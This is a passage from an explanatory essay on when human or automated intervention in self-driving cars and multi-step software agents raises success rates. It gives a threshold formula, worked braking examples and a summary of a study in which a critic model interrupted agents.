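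An unnecessary intervention can cause a crash that the car would have avoided. Suppose a driver wrongly expects a failure and brakes at 7 m/s² from 50 km/h. Another car is following one second behind, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to start braking equally hard. The second car hits the first at about 35 km/h. If the first driver had braked at 2.7 m/s², the second would have had room to stop. Ford and Uber worried about the same kind of harm when they held back automatic braking to avoid false alarms.

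### When intervening pays

Whether it is better to intervene depends on three quantities. Let p be the probability that the system will fail if nobody acts. Let r, the recovery rate, be the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes. Let d, the disruption rate, be the share of successes that intervention turns into failures. The change in the success rate is then

net gain = pr − (1 − p)d

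This is positive when p(r + d) is greater than d, so intervention helps only if

p > d/(r + d)

If a driver's intervention prevents half of the system's failures but causes a failure in 10% of the cases the system would have handled correctly, intervening raises the success rate only when the system's chance of failing exceeds about 17%. If that chance is only 5%, intervening in 100 cases prevents 2.5 failures and causes 9.5 on average, which lowers the success rate by 7 percentage points. Even if the driver could prevent every failure, the system's chance of failing would still have to exceed about 9%.

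The obstacles described above all raise the threshold, either by lowering r or by raising d. A driver who is looking away, reads too slowly or doesn't know what to do has a lower r, and one who brakes or steers roughly has a higher d.

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, set out this rule and tested it on software agents (language models that carry out tasks in several steps), without human participants. A second model, the critic, predicted whether the agent would fail. When the estimated chance of failure was high enough, the software either undid the agent's last action or added a warning for the agent. The critic predicted failures well, with an area under the curve of 0.94.

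Still, no tested version of the critic's interventions improved any of the three agents on a set of questions that they answered correctly 57% to 70% of the time on their own. Even the least harmful version lowered one agent's success rate from 64% to less than 39%. Another agent succeeded 57% of the time without interventions, 51% when the critic decided when to intervene, and 49% when interventions were equally frequent but randomly timed. Most of the harm therefore seems to have come from the interruption itself, and better timing did little to reduce it.

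Vasudev and colleagues also estimated that success would rise by just 4 to 8 points if the software intervened only in runs that would otherwise fail, because most of those runs would still fail. They then tried replacing the standard warning with a short explanation of the problem in that run. This raised one agent's success rate from 50% to 54%, still below its 57% without interventions, and lowered another's from 37% to 25%. These experiments did not test how people respond to explanations, but they show that accurate prediction can be of little use to an agent that cannot correct its mistakes.

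The rule correctly predicted a gain on simulated household tasks, where one agent failed about 89% of the time in a 50-task pilot. The recovery rate was about 12% and the disruption rate about 56%, so intervention should help when the agent fails more than 82% of the time. In the full test, the best version raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. Intervention ruined more than half of the runs that would have succeeded, but it still helped because there were so few such runs.

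The pilot had so few successes that it could give only a rough estimate of d. A car's failures, by contrast, are rare. If a car fails in one case in 1,000, a pilot of 50 cases will probably contain no failures, so it cannot show how often drivers would prevent them.

### Unequal costs and the price of waiting

The rule treats every failure as equally bad, which is a poor assumption on the road. If C_F is the harm done by the system's failure and C_D is the harm done when an intervention goes wrong, the threshold becomes

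p > dC_D / (rC_F + dC_D)

Suppose r is still 0.5 and d is still 0.1. If the car might hit a cyclist, which would be 100 times as bad as the harm an intervention might cause, the threshold falls to 0.2%. If the only risk is that the car will stop needlessly, and overriding it could cause a collision 10 times as bad as the stop, the threshold rises to 67%.

In the earlier example of an explanation tested on clips, only about 0.35% of people's predictions of failure would be correct on the road. That is far too low to justify intervening when the two kinds of harm are equal, but high enough in the cyclist example. The formula also leaves out that an unnecessary intervention may delay or frighten people even if it ends safely, and that a swerve may turn a minor collision into a serious one.

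Delay also matters, because r and d change as a failure approaches. In an invented example, a driver supervises 100 approaches to a junction, and the car would fail on 15 of them. She can slow down early on every approach, wait one second and act on the 30 that look suspicious, or act at the last moment on the 17 that look almost certain to fail.

| When she acts | Correct predictions | r | d | Failures prevented | Failures caused | Net gain |
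|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, every time | 15 of 100 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 13.5 | 1.7 | 11.8 |
| A second later | 12 of 30 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 5.4 |
| Last moment | 15 of 17 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Her predictions improve from 15% to 88% correct as she waits, but she prevents fewer failures because she has less time to act. Acting early works best here because a gentle slowdown does little harm. If slowing down caused a failure on 15% of the good approaches instead of 2%, the net gain from acting early would fall to 0.75, and waiting one second would be better.

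Advice about software agents may be wrong for drivers. In Vasudev and colleagues' experiments, nearly all the harm came from interventions in the agent's first two steps, often when it already had the right answer, so they recommend waiting. But a driver who acts early can usually brake more gently. Vasudev and colleagues also suggest letting an agent finish a task several times and choosing the best result, which is impossible for a car on the road.

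### Slowing down before anything happens

In CW-Net's cyclist tests, the driver responded to the low BIKE reading by engaging self-driving at slower speeds. This precaution avoided most of the difficulties of an emergency takeover. The driver could learn from the display over several runs and decide what to do before handing over control. The driver didn't need to know which approach would go wrong, and starting slowly on an empty track was unlikely to hurt anyone.

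A lower speed also makes a later emergency easier to handle. For example, if a driver takes 1.5 seconds to respond and then brakes at 7 m/s², the car needs about 17.5 metres to stop from 30 km/h but only 7.5 metres from 15 km/h. She still has to watch the road, but she can respond later and still stop in time. She could also switch to manual driving sooner, but that helps only if she is less likely to hit the cyclist than the supervised car is.

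The 2024 version of *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* concludes that better anticipation leads to "safer driving", but the cyclist tests did not measure this. The car had already stopped safely at the higher speeds, so the slower starts could not improve its safety record. The extra caution was justified, but that is a judgement about risk rather than a measurement of how much safer the driver became.

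Precautions are harder to take on public roads. A cyclist may appear from a side street after the driver has chosen her speed, and a car doing 15 km/h in 50 km/h traffic is itself a hazard. She could instead leave a larger gap to the car ahead, or drive manually along streets with busy cycle lanes. Any such precaution is a burden every time she takes it, including the many times when the car would have coped. She may also give it up, because her caution looks less necessary each time the backup system stops the car safely.

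Taking a precaution is probably the more realistic way to use a reading like BIKE, because the reading never changed enough for the driver to know when to take over.

### Uses that don't depend on a fast response

Supporters of such explanations can reply that corrected beliefs are useful even if no driver ever reacts in time. This is a good argument when the explanations go to engineers. Julie Shah, a senior researcher on CW-Net, told MIT News that the work shows how explanations could be used in development to improve the technology. If engineers repair the planner, they remove the fault from every car that uses it, and no driver has to notice it within seconds.

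The cyclist case shows why engineers might need an explanation to find a fault at all. The car kept stopping safely, so its behaviour gave them no reason to investigate, but the BIKE reading did. The reading was much less helpful for choosing a repair. It might have led engineers to add more cyclists to the training data, which would not have supplied the planner's missing input features.

Kenny's group acknowledges that CW-Net can show that the car is stopping because the scene resembles training scenes with a stopped vehicle, but not why the planner treats them as similar. Engineers still need recordings, replays and experiments to work that out. To test whether CW-Net helps them fix faults, researchers could give two groups of engineers the same recordings, show CW-Net's concepts to only one group, and count how many faults each group finds and correctly repairs.

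Corrected beliefs can also improve training. Once engineers have confirmed a fault, drivers can practise the response so that they don't have to work it out in an emergency. The AAA Foundation's finding that drivers with better mental models responded sooner supports this. But practice without a deadline may be a poor guide to how someone will behave under pressure. In the smaller experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, people's tendency to follow bad advice in their first five minutes predicted their later behaviour only if those minutes had a timer, though the comparison was small (41 people).

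A company can also use what it learns to decide where its cars should drive themselves. It could keep them off streets with many cyclists until engineers have repaired the planner. Before doing so, it could check the suspected fault against many recorded drives. This check is important because concept labels can be wrong, and trusting them could lead the company to exclude the wrong streets.

None of these uses shows that a driver can catch a silent failure in time, so a manufacturer could not cite them as evidence that drivers can safely supervise the car. The Rundown similarly says that helping people who supervise tests to recognise and investigate suspicious reasoning is promising, but that researchers still have to show that the insight comes early enough for reliable intervention.
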